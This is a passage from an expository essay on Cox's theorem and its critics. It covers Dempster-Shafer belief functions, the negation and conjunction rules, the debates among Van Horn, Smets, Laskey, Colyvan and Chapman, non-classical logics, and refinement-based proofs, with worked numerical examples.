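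Shafer (1981), in *Two Theories of Probability*, applied his theory of belief functions to the history of his own house. An elderly neighbour recalled, hesitantly, that it had once been the office of a small gravel quarry. Shafer had no evidence against this but did not fully trust the neighbour's memory, so he committed 0.2 of his belief to the report and none to its denial. A Bayesian who gave the report a probability of 0.2 would have to give its denial 0.8, even with no evidence for the denial.

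Shafer's other evidence was stronger. He committed 0.8 to the claim that the partition between the sections was the original outside wall, and 0.98 to the claim that it rested on the concrete floor. Neither claim alone shows which section came first, but together they imply that the concrete section did, because Shafer dismissed as fantastic the idea that somebody had jacked up an old wall and poured concrete beneath it. Dempster's rule for combining independent evidence multiplies the two figures, which gives that conclusion a belief of 0.784. Adding Shafer's three other items raises this to about 0.98, while belief that the oak section came first stays at 0.

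### A belief function that breaks the negation rule

Suppose an astronomer thinks the star Sirius may have planets with life, planets without life, or no planets. She commits 0.1 of her belief to planets without life, 0.2 to no planets, and 0.4 to planets, without specifying whether they have life. She leaves the remaining 0.3 uncommitted.

We can also ask how much of her belief does not count against an event. This upper value is 1 minus her belief in the event's negation. (Writers on belief functions call it the event's plausibility, which is not Cox's use of the word.)

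| Event | Belief in it | Belief in its negation | Upper value | Upper value of its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Lifeless planets | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Planets | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Impossible event | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The negation rule fails for both measures. Her beliefs in life and in the impossible event are both 0, but her beliefs in their negations are 0.3 and 1, so S(0) would need two values. Her upper values for "planets" and "lifeless planets" are both 0.8, but the upper values of their negations are 0.5 and 0.9, so S(0.8) would also need two values.

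The conjunction rule still holds for the upper values. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) explains in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that Dempster's way of conditioning on an event discards the belief committed wholly outside it and rescales the rest. When the astronomer learns that there are planets, the 0.2 for no planets is discarded. Of the remaining 0.8, 0.7 is compatible with life, so the upper value of life given planets is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Multiplying this by the upper value of planets gives 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7, the upper value of life in the table.

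The same holds for any belief function, because under Dempster conditioning the upper value of V' given V equals the upper value of "V and V'" divided by that of V. Upper values therefore satisfy Cox's conjunction rule with F as ordinary multiplication, which is associative, smooth and strictly increasing. None of the repairs to F in the two preceding sections excludes them. Only the negation rule does, so an argument from Cox's theorem against Dempster-Shafer theory is only as strong as the case for that rule.

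The astronomer's two numbers together obey a negation rule. If an event has belief b and upper value u, its negation has belief 1 − u and upper value 1 − b. She rejects the demand that one of the two numbers be enough.

### Equal shares for Sirius

Shafer himself used Sirius in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, in a passage that Van Horn quotes. Most of us know nothing about whether there is life around the star. If we express this ignorance as equal probabilities for "life" and "no life", life gets 1/2. If we instead give equal probabilities to the astronomer's three possibilities, life gets 1/3, although we have learned nothing new. Shafer would leave all our belief uncommitted, so that belief in life and belief in its absence are both 0 on either list.

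Van Horn offers two replies. The first is that nobody is ever completely ignorant, though he grants that complete ignorance is useful as a limiting case. He prefers the second, that the two lists express different information. The longer list has no entry for "life but no planets", so whoever wrote it knows that life needs planets.

A calculation supports him. Someone who has thought about both life and planets but sees no connection between them has four possibilities, one for each combination. If she gives them equal probabilities, life gets 2/4, the same answer as from the shorter list. If she then learns that life needs planets, she rules out "life but no planets", and ordinary conditioning gives life 1/3. The two answers differ because she has learned something.

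But the answer still depends on choices that carry no information about life. Suppose she distinguishes between one planet and several, so that her possibilities are no planets, one planet with life, one without, several planets with life and several without. If she gives each an equal share, life gets 2/5. She knows no more than she did with the three-item list and has only described the planets in more detail.

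Van Horn therefore explains why 1/2 and 1/3 only appear to contradict each other, but not which number an ignorant person should use. He concedes that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and don't agree on which is right. Jaynes's method, which looks for changes to a problem that leave the information the same, sometimes yields several answers and sometimes none. Van Horn adds that the rapid spread of Bayesian methods among scientists suggests the difficulty need not be serious in practice.

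The example doesn't refute Cox's assumptions, because they don't require people to divide probability equally among the possibilities. People who assign 1/2, 1/3 and 2/5 all obey his rules. Shafer has a case against using a single number only if that number ought to show how little the person who holds it knows.

A defender of using a single number can say that ignorance is reflected in how the number changes with evidence. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The probability of heads is 1/2 for both. After one toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 1 for the other. Kathryn Laskey of George Mason University defended this approach, which uses probabilities of probabilities, in a mailing-list message of May 1999. She pointed out that such a model always reduces to a single probability,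 which can change dramatically with new evidence.

### The patient who coughs

Laskey was taking part in an argument about the negation rule between Van Horn and Philippe Smets, whose transferable belief model is a version of Shafer's theory. Smets did not think the rule was compulsory. He suggested requiring only that the values of V and "not V" add up to at most 1.

Smets gave the example of a man who may have lung cancer and whose cough supports that diagnosis a little. If beliefs are probabilities, our belief that he does not have lung cancer must fall. Smets disliked this because he did not think support for lung cancer should reduce belief in everything else the man might have.

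Van Horn answered that exactly one of the two propositions is true, so any evidence for lung cancer is evidence against its absence. He argued that raising one belief without lowering the other would mean admitting that both propositions could be true at once, which contradicts deductive logic.

Laskey explained how belief functions avoid this, although she did not favour them herself, mainly because she doubted that Dempster's way of updating on evidence was justifiable. She gave illustrative numbers:

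| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cough | 0.000001 | 0.95 | 0.049999 |
| After the cough | 0.00001 | 0.95 | 0.04999 |

The extra belief in lung cancer comes from uncommitted belief, so nobody has to suppose that the man both has and does not have cancer. But the negation rule fails, because S(0.95) would have to equal 0.000001 before the cough and 0.00001 after it.

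Laskey also challenged the appeal to deductive logic. In logic, a proposition may be proved, disproved or neither. Someone who has neither proved nor disproved V has no obvious reason to divide a total belief of 1 between V and "not V". Belief functions give both V and "not V" the value 0 in this case, and the value of V rises to 1 if someone proves it.

The three-valued assignment satisfies the negation rule because it gives the value 1/2 to a proposition that is neither proved nor disproved. A belief function instead gives 0 both to a disproved proposition and to one that nobody has any evidence for, so a belief of 0 in V does not determine the belief in "not V".

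Smets made a similar point in his answer to Van Horn: certainty that V is true implies a belief of 0 in "not V", but the converse is not true. Van Horn saw that they meant different things by "belief". He stood by his argument for theories that use a single number and said he had no opinion about theories that use more, which he had not studied in detail.

With that restriction, the argument assumes what Smets disputes. If one number has to run from "certainly false" to "certainly true", evidence that moves V up the scale must move "not V" down it. A scale on which 0 means "no support" does not work this way, and nothing in deductive logic forbids such a scale. Smets's example doesn't prove much either. Using Laskey's figure for lung cancer, a cough would lower a Bayesian's probability of no lung cancer from 0.999999 to 0.99999, and few people would think that drop unjustified.

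### What the simpler theory is good for

Pearl interprets belief in V as the probability that the evidence proves V. The evidence may prove neither V nor "not V", so the two beliefs can add up to less than 1. On this reading, a belief function gives ordinary probabilities, but they are probabilities of the event "the evidence proves V". Cox's rules could still hold for the plausibility of V itself.

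Pearl then asks why anybody would want to know the probability that the evidence proves V. An engineer looking for the fault in a circuit wants the probability that a component is faulty. Relying instead on the probability that it must be faulty, for lack of any other explanation, could lead to bad decisions about which parts to test or replace. Pearl found only one kind of question to which the whole theory gives the right answer. An example is asking, years after a construction project, how probable it is that a certain decision was unavoidable.

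Van Horn argues for one number on pragmatic grounds. It is the simplest choice, and it lets a person choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose somebody offers to trade tickets that pay $100 if Shafer's house was once a quarry office. If the probability is 0.6, the fair price is $60. If we instead read the belief of 0.2 and the upper value of 1 as limits on a probability, as Dempster first did, we should buy below $20 and sell only at $100, and we have no guidance in between.

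This argument doesn't beg the question, but it only gives us a reason to use probabilities when we have to act, while Cox's theorem was supposed to show that anyone who grades beliefs sensibly is already using them. Van Horn himself says that simplicity counts only if the resulting theory is satisfactory in other respects. He ended his guide by naming the single number as perhaps the most important area of disagreement. Van Horn (2017) later proved a theorem that derives the single number instead of assuming it.

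The objections to one number do not show that two are enough. Pearl describes somebody who knows that each of two events has probability 1/2 but knows nothing about how they are related. Each of the four combinations of the events and their negations could have any probability from 0 to 1/2, so she should commit no belief to any single combination. But she should have a belief of 1/2 in each event and in each negation. These four propositions each cover a different pair of combinations, so each pair needs its own commitment of 1/2. These commitments add up to 2, but they must total 1, so no belief function can represent this ordinary state of partial knowledge.

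In 1981 Shafer held that Bayesian theory and the theory of belief functions are both tools for organising judgments. He argued that Bayesians in practice seldom start with a probability distribution and then condition it on the evidence, because they usually could not have anticipated the evidence. In his view, Bayesian theory as practised can be defended only by how well it organises judgments, and belief functions are on a par with it in that respect. His exchange with Van Horn later reached print. Shafer's list of publications includes nine pages of comments on Van Horn's guide, published in 2004 in the same journal as the guide.

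### Nine sets of inputs for "and"

The conjunction rule makes the plausibility of "V and V'" depend on the plausibility of V and that of V' given V. These are two of the four obvious candidates; the others are the plausibility of V' and that of V given V'. The four candidates form fifteen nonempty sets of inputs. Since "V and V'" is the same event as "V' and V", sets that differ only by swapping the two events count as one, which leaves nine.

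In 1969 the engineer Myron Tribus tried to rule out every alternative to Cox's choice. Van Horn repeated the exercise and found that it rules out only five of them.

| Inputs to F | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| V' | Out | If V' is certain, F(1) must equal the plausibility of V, whatever V is |
| V' given V | Out | If V' is the same event as V, F(1) must equal the plausibility of V |
| V'; V' given V | Out | If V' is certain, F(1, 1) must equal the plausibility of V |
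| V' given V; V given V' | Out | If V' is the same event as V, F(1, 1) must equal the plausibility of V |
| V; V' | Out | The inputs do not show whether the events are compatible |
| V; V' given V | Left | Cox's choice |
| V; V'; V' given V | Left | |
| V; V' given V; V given V' | Left | |
| All four | Left | |

The fifth candidate fails, although it is the most tempting, since many people would expect the plausibility of a conjunction to depend only on how plausible each part is. For a fair die, "at most 3" has plausibility 1/2. Its conjunction with another event of plausibility 1/2 has plausibility 1/2 if the other event is also "at most 3", 1/3 if it is "1, 2 or 4", 1/6 if it is "even", and 0 if it is "at least 4". The inputs are 1/2 and 1/2 every time, so no function of them can give all four answers.

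Van Horn's argument does not need the die. Combining an event of plausibility x with itself requires F(x, x) = x, and combining it with its negation requires F(x, S(x)) = 0, where 0 stands for impossibility. Suppose the event is as plausible as its negation, so that S(x) = x. Then x = F(x, x) = F(x, S(x)) = 0, so the event would be impossible even though it is as plausible as its negation. A defender of the candidate must therefore deny that any event is as plausible as its negation. She must also give up the continuity of S, because a continuous, decreasing S always has a point where S(x) = x.

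Even then she gets an odd result. If rain has plausibility 0.3 and no rain has 0.7, F(0.3, 0.7) must be 0, because it cannot both rain and not rain. Now suppose that a friend's winning a chess game, which has nothing to do with the weather, also has plausibility 0.7. The same F then gives plausibility 0 to rain and a win together, although both could happen.

The four remaining candidates all include Cox's two inputs. Tribus claimed to rule out the last two in the table because they lead to plausibilities conditional on contradictory information. Van Horn finds this unconvincing, since we can assign such plausibilities an arbitrary value. Tribus left ruling out the remaining rival as an exercise for the student. Van Horn concludes that there is "no completely compelling reason" to choose any one of the four, and prefers Cox's because it is the simplest and many people find it intuitive.

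Caticha tries to complete the argument with associativity, starting from the seven candidates that have at least two inputs. For the rule with inputs V, V' and "V' given V", he considers the plausibility of "A and B and C". If we combine A and B first, the plausibility of A given B is one of the inputs. If we combine B and C first, we later need the plausibility of A given "B and C", but never that of A given B alone. The two results must be equal, so the first cannot change when the plausibility of A given B changes. Either the rule does not depend on its conditional input, which leaves the rule with V and V' that we have already excluded, or it does not depend on the plausibility of "A and B" as a whole, which leaves Cox's rule.

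This step varies one input while the others stay fixed, which Caticha justifies by saying that a generally applicable theory must allow the inputs to vary independently. If probability is the correct theory, the inputs cannot vary independently in the rule that uses all four. For example, if V has probability 0.5, V' given V has 0.4 and V given V' has 0.8, then "V and V'" has probability 0.2, and V' must have probability 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. None of the four numbers can change while the other three stay fixed. Caticha's elimination is therefore more convincing for the rules with three inputs than for the one with four.

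Norton objects to the whole approach. He thinks the conjunction rule will seem uncontroversial only to people who already regard plausibilities as probabilities and expect the product rule, and he calls the assumption behind the negation rule "alien and arbitrary". The elimination partly answers his objection about "and", because the cases that exclude the first four candidates use only events that are certain and repeated events, and no probabilities. But it assumes that some function of these four numbers gives the plausibility of the conjunction. Someone who thinks this plausibility also depends on how much evidence lies behind each number, or on what the propositions are about, would not accept that assumption.

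### One rule for every subject

Cox's rules also require the same functions, S for "not" and F for "and", to apply to different propositions. Halpern states the rules with one S and one F for a whole domain, and Van Horn and Caticha extend this to every subject and state of information. Cox's axioms give no reason why the rule for combining beliefs about dice should also apply to beliefs about witnesses.

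The elimination of the fifth candidate depends on this demand. Suppose a domain has only three outcomes, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Its eight events have eight different probabilities, from 0 to 7/7, so we can identify an event from its probability. If V has probability 3/7 and V' has 6/7, then V consists of the outcomes with probabilities 1/7 and 2/7, and V' of those with 2/7 and 4/7. They share the outcome with probability 2/7, so F(3/7, 6/7) = 2/7. Similar reasoning gives F a value for every other pair of probabilities, and the values remain consistent when we condition on any event in the domain.

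On this domain, the plausibilities of V and V' therefore determine that of "V and V'". The rule fails once its user also considers a fair seven-sided die. "At most 3" has plausibility 3/7 and "at most 6" has 6/7. Because the first implies the second, their conjunction has plausibility 3/7, but the rule gives 2/7.

A good reason to want one rule is that people combine propositions from different subjects. Suppose somebody multiplies plausibilities for coins but uses the min rule whenever testimony is involved. She considers two tosses of a fair coin and a witness whose honesty has plausibility 1/2, all unrelated to one another. If she combines the two tosses first, "both heads" gets 1/4, and adding the witness gives the smaller of 1/4 and 1/2, which is 1/4. If she combines the second toss with the witness first, she gets 1/2, and adding the first toss gives 1/2 again, so the same conjunction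 has two different plausibilities.

This argument doesn't apply to someone who keeps her subjects strictly apart. It also doesn't determine which single rule to use, because someone who used the min rule for coins and witnesses alike would get the same answer from either grouping.

### Values without a complete order

Some theories drop the real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the plausibility relations that Nir Friedman and Halpern introduced in 1995 as the most general of the common ways to represent uncertainty, because they satisfy the weakest axioms. Friedman and Halpern's plausibility measures take values from any partially ordered set, so some pairs of values may have no ranking. The main requirement is that an event be at least as plausible as any event it contains.

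Probabilities, belief functions and possibility measures all fit this definition. It is so general that it implies little by itself: the plausibility of V need not determine that of "not V", and there need not be any F. Halpern later added operations for "or" and "and" that resemble addition and multiplication. These let him extend Bayesian networks, which split a large probability calculation into many small ones, to plausibility values that are not real numbers.

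Like Cox, Jörg Zimmermann and Armin Cremers begin with rules for combining degrees of confidence, but they do not assume that the degrees are real numbers. In their confidence spaces, the values turn out to lie between 0 and 1 in a partially ordered ring. This is a system whose elements we can add, subtract and multiply, as we can with whole numbers, but where we cannot always rank one element against another.

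For example, the forecaster could give each event a pair of numbers, one from each of her two models, and rank one event above another only if both of its numbers are higher. Rain then has the value (0.3, 0.6), snow has (0.5, 0.3) and dry weather has (0.2, 0.1). Dry weather ranks below the other two, but neither rain nor snow ranks above the other. To negate an event, she subtracts both of its numbers from 1. To find the value of "A and B", she multiplies the pair for A by the pair for B given A, first number by first and second by second. Rain or snow has the value (0.8, 0.9), and rain given rain or snow has (0.375, 0.667). Multiplying these gives (0.3, 0.6), which is the value of rain.

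Her pairs therefore obey the negation rule, the conjunction rule and the associativity equation, as well as the sum and product rules of probability. She lacks only a way to rank every pair, so she has no rule for choosing between a bet on rain and a bet on snow.

She can get a single probability for each event by deciding how much she trusts each model. With equal trust, rain has probability 0.45 and snow 0.4. But if she learns that it will rain or snow, she must also revise her trust, because the models gave that event different probabilities, 0.8 and 0.9. Her probability for rain becomes 0.45/0.85, or about 0.529. If she kept equal trust and averaged the models' revised probabilities, she would get about 0.521.

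The two numbers of a belief function recover less. Pairs of beliefs and upper values obey a negation rule, but no single conjunction rule covers them all. Return to Sirius, and consider two astronomers who commit their belief as follows:

| Committed to | First astronomer | Second astronomer |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lifeless planets | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No planets | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Planets, with or without life | 0.2 | 0.2 |
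| Life or no planets | 0.1 | 0 |
| No life, with or without planets | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both have a belief of 0.5 in planets, with an upper value of 0.9. Given planets, both have a belief of about 0.22 in life, with an upper value of about 0.67. But one has a belief of 0.1 in life and the other 0.2, even though the four numbers that ought to determine the result are the same for both.

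The forecaster's example also shows that requiring a real number excludes little by itself. She could pack each pair into one real number by taking digits from its two members in turn, so that (0.35, 0.10) becomes 0.3150 and (0.30, 0.20) becomes 0.3200. This loses no information, so functions S and F still exist for the packed numbers. If the second input to F stands for (0.9, 0.3), the first pair gives (0.315, 0.030), which packs into 0.301350, and the second gives (0.27, 0.06), which packs into 0.2076. Raising the first input from 0.3150 to 0.3200 has lowered the output, so F is not increasing. The order of the packed numbers no longer shows which event is more believable, and the assumption that F is strictly increasing excludes them.

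## The assumption of classical logic

The forecaster, the astronomer and Shafer with his old house disagree with Cox about numbers, but they all use classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" that textbooks teach with truth tables. They treat a proposition as a set of outcomes, so it is either true or false on each outcome, whether or not anybody knows which. Cox's proof depends on this logic, and some critics deny that it suits everything people are uncertain about.

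### Where the proof uses it

Deriving the product rule takes only a little logic. Van Horn requires equivalent propositions, those with the same truth value in every row of a truth table, to have the same plausibility. Without this requirement, a reasoner could assign different plausibilities to "(A and B) and C" and "A and (B and C)", and the argument for associativity would fail. The requirement is mild because one can always check equivalence with a truth table. A reasoner need not immediately see everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

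Negation needs more. The equation S(S(x)) = x holds only because "not not A" is equivalent to A.

The second negation equation, y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)), also depends on double negation. The left side is the plausibility of "U2 but not U3". The right side comes from negating "not U2", so strictly it is the plausibility of "not not U2, and not U3". The two sides are guaranteed to be equal only if "not not U2" is the same as U2. Without double negation, the proof loses both equations for S and does not reach the sum rule.

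Under the law of excluded middle, "A or not A" is always true. Since A and "not A" exclude each other, a sum rule that makes their probabilities add up to 1 is valid only if "A or not A" is certain. If it were less than certain, the two probabilities would add up to less than 1.

A reasoner who accepts Cox's rules, double negation and De Morgan's law must also accept excluded middle, the law that "V or not V" holds for every proposition V. Given V, V is certain, so by the negation rule "not V" is impossible. The conjunction rule then makes "V and not V" impossible on any information, so "not (V and not V)" is certain. By De Morgan's law this is equivalent to "not V or not not V", and by double negation to "V or not V". Anyone who doubts excluded middle must therefore give up one of Cox's rules or another law of classical logic.

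### A logic without excluded middle

Intuitionistic logic grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who equated mathematical truth with proof. An intuitionist asserts "A or not A" only if she can prove A or prove "not A".

Suppose she has lost track of whether a conjecture, A, has been settled. She gives weight 0.5 to its having been proved, 0.2 to its having been refuted, and 0.3 to its still being open, in which case it might yet be proved or refuted. "Not A" holds only if A can never be proved, so it holds if the conjecture has been refuted but not if it is open. Her plausibilities are then 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "not A" and 0.7 for "A or not A".

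The negation of "A or not A" would require a situation in which neither a proof nor a refutation of A could ever turn up. No such situation exists, so the negation has plausibility 0, and the negation of the negation has plausibility 1. Since "A or not A" has plausibility 0.7, applying S, the function that gives the plausibility of a statement's negation, turns 0.7 into 0. Applying it again gives 1 instead of 0.7. The product rule still works, because A has plausibility 5/7 given "A or not A", and 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5, the plausibility of A.

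A betting argument gives these beliefs some support. Jeff Paris studied bets that pay according to a set of truth assignments that need not be classical, and showed that a person avoids a sure loss only if her beliefs are weighted averages of those assignments. The intuitionist's three weights give such an average if a bet on A pays only when somebody has proved A. Some philosophers defend an "intuitionistic Bayesianism", in which rational beliefs follow the probability rules suited to intuitionistic logic. De Finetti's betting argument thus adapts to a change of logic more easily than Cox's proof, whose equations for S no longer follow.

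A reader of Van Horn's blog, Bayesium, argued that intuitionistic logic shows why the restriction to a single number is a bad idea. Van Horn answered that a more recent theorem derives the single number from properties of classical propositional logic. That does not answer someone who rejects classical logic, but the reader's diagnosis was also wrong, because the intuitionist above gives every proposition a single number but lacks double negation.

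### Colyvan's objection

The philosopher Mark Colyvan's criticism of Cox's theorem centres on its assumption of classical logic. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), he distinguished the theorem from the more controversial thesis that the probability calculus is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Because the theorem assumes classical logic, it cannot support the thesis for statements that may not obey that logic.

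The works cited in Colyvan's paper cover several subjects where philosophers have doubted excluded middle, including intuitionistic mathematics and statements about things that do not exist. Some philosophers consider "the present king of France is bald", for example, neither true nor false.

Colyvan also cites Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, which discusses what people before Newton meant by "heavier than". They did not distinguish mass from weight, so the term might have meant either. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs less. If someone before Newton had called the Moon rock heavier, no measurement of the rocks would settle whether he was right.

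Colyvan also cites work on quantum logic. Propositions about a quantum system do not form a Boolean structure (one that obeys the classical laws), because "A and (B or C)" can differ from "(A and B) or (A and C)". Physicists have applied Cox's method to these non-Boolean structures, hoping to derive quantum probabilities as Cox derived ordinary ones.

Colyvan's *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?* (2008) presented the argument to risk analysts, using vagueness to give examples of what he considered non-probabilistic uncertainty. "Tall" has borderline cases, so a man of 178 centimetres may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, even if we know his height exactly. Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment*, a blog post on the article, applies the same point to the claim that an ecosystem's biodiversity is declining, since both the measure of biodiversity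 and the ecosystem's boundaries are vague.

In a passage quoted there, Colyvan maintains that "no adequate defense of classical logic in domains employing vague predicates is possible" and concludes that such domains require non-probabilistic methods. He also mocks Morgan and Henrion's risk analysis textbook for claiming that linguistic imprecision is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking", a claim in which he counts at least four vague terms.

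Colyvan's argument limits the range of Cox's theorem. But not every domain with a vague word needs another calculus, because analysts can often replace the word with a precise one before they calculate.

### Degrees of truth and degrees of plausibility

The usual reply to Colyvan's examples is that they concern degrees of truth, whereas Cox's theorem concerns degrees of plausibility. "Jim is tall" may be only partly true, but its partial truth is not uncertainty about Jim. Dubois and Prade, whom Van Horn quotes, complained that de Finetti had made this distinction long ago but most artificial-intelligence researchers had forgotten it.

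We can keep the two quantities separate by using probabilities for Jim's height and degrees of truth for how well "tall" fits each height. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith combines them by identifying degree of belief with expected truth value. Suppose Jim is equally likely to be five feet ten, where "tall" is true to degree 0.4, or six feet two, where it is true to degree 0.9. The expected truth value of "Jim is tall" is 0.65.

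This proposal conflicts with Cox's rules if we use the fuzzy rules for truth, which take the minimum for "and" and subtract from 1 for "not". "Jim is tall and not tall" then has truth value 0.4 at the lower height and 0.1 at the greater one, so its expected truth value is 0.25. Cox's rules would make the statement impossible. So the distinction between truth and plausibility protects the theorem only if we don't combine them in this way.

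Van Horn suggests two practical ways to handle vague sentences. As an engineering approximation, we can treat some of them, such as "Jim has a beard", as true or false. More generally, we can replace a vague sentence with a report that someone said it. "Mary said that Jim is tall" is either true or false, even though "Jim is tall" may be neither.

Mary's report that Jim is tall can serve as ordinary evidence about his height. Suppose that Jim is equally likely to be five feet ten, six feet or six feet two, and that Mary calls men of these heights tall with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. Once she has called Jim tall, the probability that he is at least six feet rises from 2/3 to 1.5/1.7, or about 0.88.

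This works when the vague sentence is a source of information, but not when it is the question to be answered. An official who must decide whether an ecosystem's biodiversity is declining learns little from the probability that an ecologist would say so. She can instead choose an index, such as the number of bird species, and assess the probability that it has fallen. But the choice of index then matters as much as the probability, and Cox's theorem does not address that choice.

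Van Horn (2017) replies most directly to Colyvan in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, saying that he aims to extend classical propositional logic and does not try to address intuitionistic logic. This concedes Colyvan's main point. Colyvan's objection leaves the theorem true, but it undermines Jaynes's claim that the theorem yields the only consistent rules for inference of any kind.

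Classical logic alone also does not justify Cox's rules. Terenin and Draper, in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, defend the negation rule by noting that every proposition in a Boolean algebra has exactly one negation. They infer that the probability of a proposition should determine the probability of its negation. But two propositions with the same plausibility can have different negations, and nothing in the algebra requires those negations to be equally plausible. Belief functions, for example, keep classical logic but break the negation rule.

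### "All" and "some"

The writer David Chapman, who used to work in artificial intelligence, accepts classical logic but objects that propositional logic is only a small part of it. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his website Meaningness, he points out that logicians usually use "logic" to mean predicate calculus, which can also express "all", "some" and relations between things. Propositional logic represents "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three unrelated letters, so it cannot derive the last from the other two.

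One of Chapman's examples is "every vertebrate has a father". In predicate calculus, this becomes

for all x, if x is a vertebrate, then there is some y such that y is the father of x.

If we have a complete, finite list of animals, we can replace "all" and "some" with "and" and "or". Suppose there are three young animals and their only possible fathers are Arthur and Harold. "Every one of them has a father" then means that Arthur or Harold is the father of the first, and Arthur or Harold is the father of the second, and likewise for the third. This sentence contains six basic propositions, which can be true or false in 64 combinations. The sentence is true in 27 of them. A reasoner can assign a probability to each combination and add up the probabilities of those 27, so Cox's theorem applies.

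Chapman's own sentence doesn't come with such a list. If we add that the father of a vertebrate is a vertebrate and that nobody is his own ancestor, then the existence of one vertebrate implies infinitely many, because the line of fathers never ends. (This doesn't hold in biology, because the earliest vertebrates had ancestors that were not vertebrates, and "vertebrate" may be vague at that boundary.) Predicate calculus can express such a claim in a few lines, but no finite combination of propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not" can.

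Cox's rules relate the probabilities of finite conjunctions but do not fully determine the probability of an infinite one. That probability cannot exceed the probability of any finite part of the conjunction, but the rules allow it to be lower than the limit of those probabilities as more conjuncts are included. Terenin and Draper add a continuity axiom to rule this out.

Even with that axiom, much depends on the starting probabilities. If each vertebrate independently has a father with probability 0.99, the probability that a thousand of them all do is about 0.00004, and for an infinite number it is 0. If we start with probability 1/2 that a strict law gives every vertebrate a father, and 1/2 that the independent chances apply, then 300 vertebrates with fathers raise the probability of the law to about 0.95. Chapman later learned of an exception, Tremblay's salamander, an all-female species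 without fathers, and a single such case reduces the probability of the law to 0.

Chapman went further and said that probability theory does not cover reasoning from particular cases to general statements, although statistical inference can be used for it in some cases. He imagined DNA tests that give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father and 0.99 that Harold is, while the probability that Arthur and Harold are the same animal is 0.01. He asked how this should change our belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father.

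Probability theory does answer this question. Suppose that Edward is a vertebrate and that all three figures rest on the same information. If Arthur and Harold are both his fathers and are different animals, the general statement is false. The probability that at least one of these three conditions fails is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, so the general statement has a probability of at most 0.03. However, the calculation relies on predicate calculus to show that the three conditions contradict the general statement. Chapman is therefore wrong about this example but right that another kind of logic is also needed.

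In his published answer, Van Horn agreed that probability theory does not extend predicate calculus, and said he had thought this too obvious to mention. He added that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and had failed to identify which logic probability extends. In Van Horn's view, we use predicate calculus to build mathematical models of the world and reason about their properties, and then use probability to reason about which model is right.

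*Probability Does Extend Logic*, another reply to Chapman, treats his criticisms as mostly complaints about notation and the ambiguity of English. It reports finding no specific problem in which a logical conclusion was outside the domain of probability. This reply is fair for the DNA tests and for any finite list, but less convincing for formulas that put one probability inside another with "for all" in between, since according to Chapman nobody has a general theory of what such formulas mean.

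Chapman's objection refutes the claim that probability covers all of logic, which is one reading of Jaynes's phrase "probability theory as extended logic". It doesn't affect the truth of Cox's theorem, and Chapman acknowledges that Cox explicitly limited his discussion to propositional logic.

The weakness of propositional logic is also useful to Cox. Each possible answer to his question about sums of cubes is a statement about infinitely many numbers, but propositional logic treats it as a single unanalysed proposition, which can have any plausibility. If Cox's theorem required beliefs to respect every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic, any answer that those axioms prove would have to be certain before anyone had calculated anything. But propositional logic also does not link the answers to the calculations up to a million that made some of them more likely, so the reasoner has to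 supply that link herself.

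## Replacing density with refinement or repeated events

Even if plausibility is a single number and the logic is classical, the gap that Halpern found on finite domains remains. Paris's density condition closes it, but a finite domain such as two dice cannot satisfy that condition. Several later proofs keep the finite domain and assume only that it can be enlarged, by drawing a finer distinction or repeating the experiment, without changing the plausibilities already assigned. Halpern also enlarged the domain, with an endless series of coin tosses, but he had to assume density for the enlarged domain, which the later proofs try to avoid.

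### Splitting an outcome

Arnborg and Sjödin keep the conjunction rule and add these conditions:

- Non-informative refinement: we may split any event by a new distinction, and give one part any plausibility already in use, while all the old plausibilities stay as they were.
- Information independence: we may draw two new distinctions within the same event in such a way that learning how one turns out does not affect the plausibility of the other.
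- A strictly increasing function G gives the plausibility of "V or V'" from those of V and V' when they exclude each other.

Suppose we roll a die and also ask whether a coin in another room shows heads. The outcome "4" splits into "4 with heads" and "4 with tails", each with plausibility 1/2 given "4", and "4" itself keeps its plausibility of 1/6.

Some people violate the condition on refinement, though it sounds harmless. In the Sirius example, someone who divides her belief equally among the possibilities raises her belief in life from 1/3 to 2/5 just by distinguishing one planet from several. She has learned nothing about Sirius, so non-informative refinement requires her belief in life to stay at 1/3.

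A single split also excludes Halpern's twelve-point example. Point 4 has plausibility 5/11 given {4, 5}, and {4, 5} has plausibility 11/19 given {4, 5, 6}. The value 3/5 occurs elsewhere in the domain, so we may split point 4 into 4a and 4b and give 4a plausibility 3/5 given point 4. The chain from 4a up to {4, 5, 6} then has successive plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. As with the nineteen-sided die, this forces F(3/5, 5/19) to be 3/19, but the example sets it at (3 − δ)/19.

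If two independent distinctions within the same event have plausibilities x and y, their conjunction has plausibility F(x, y) or F(y, x), depending on which we consider first, so F(x, y) = F(y, x).

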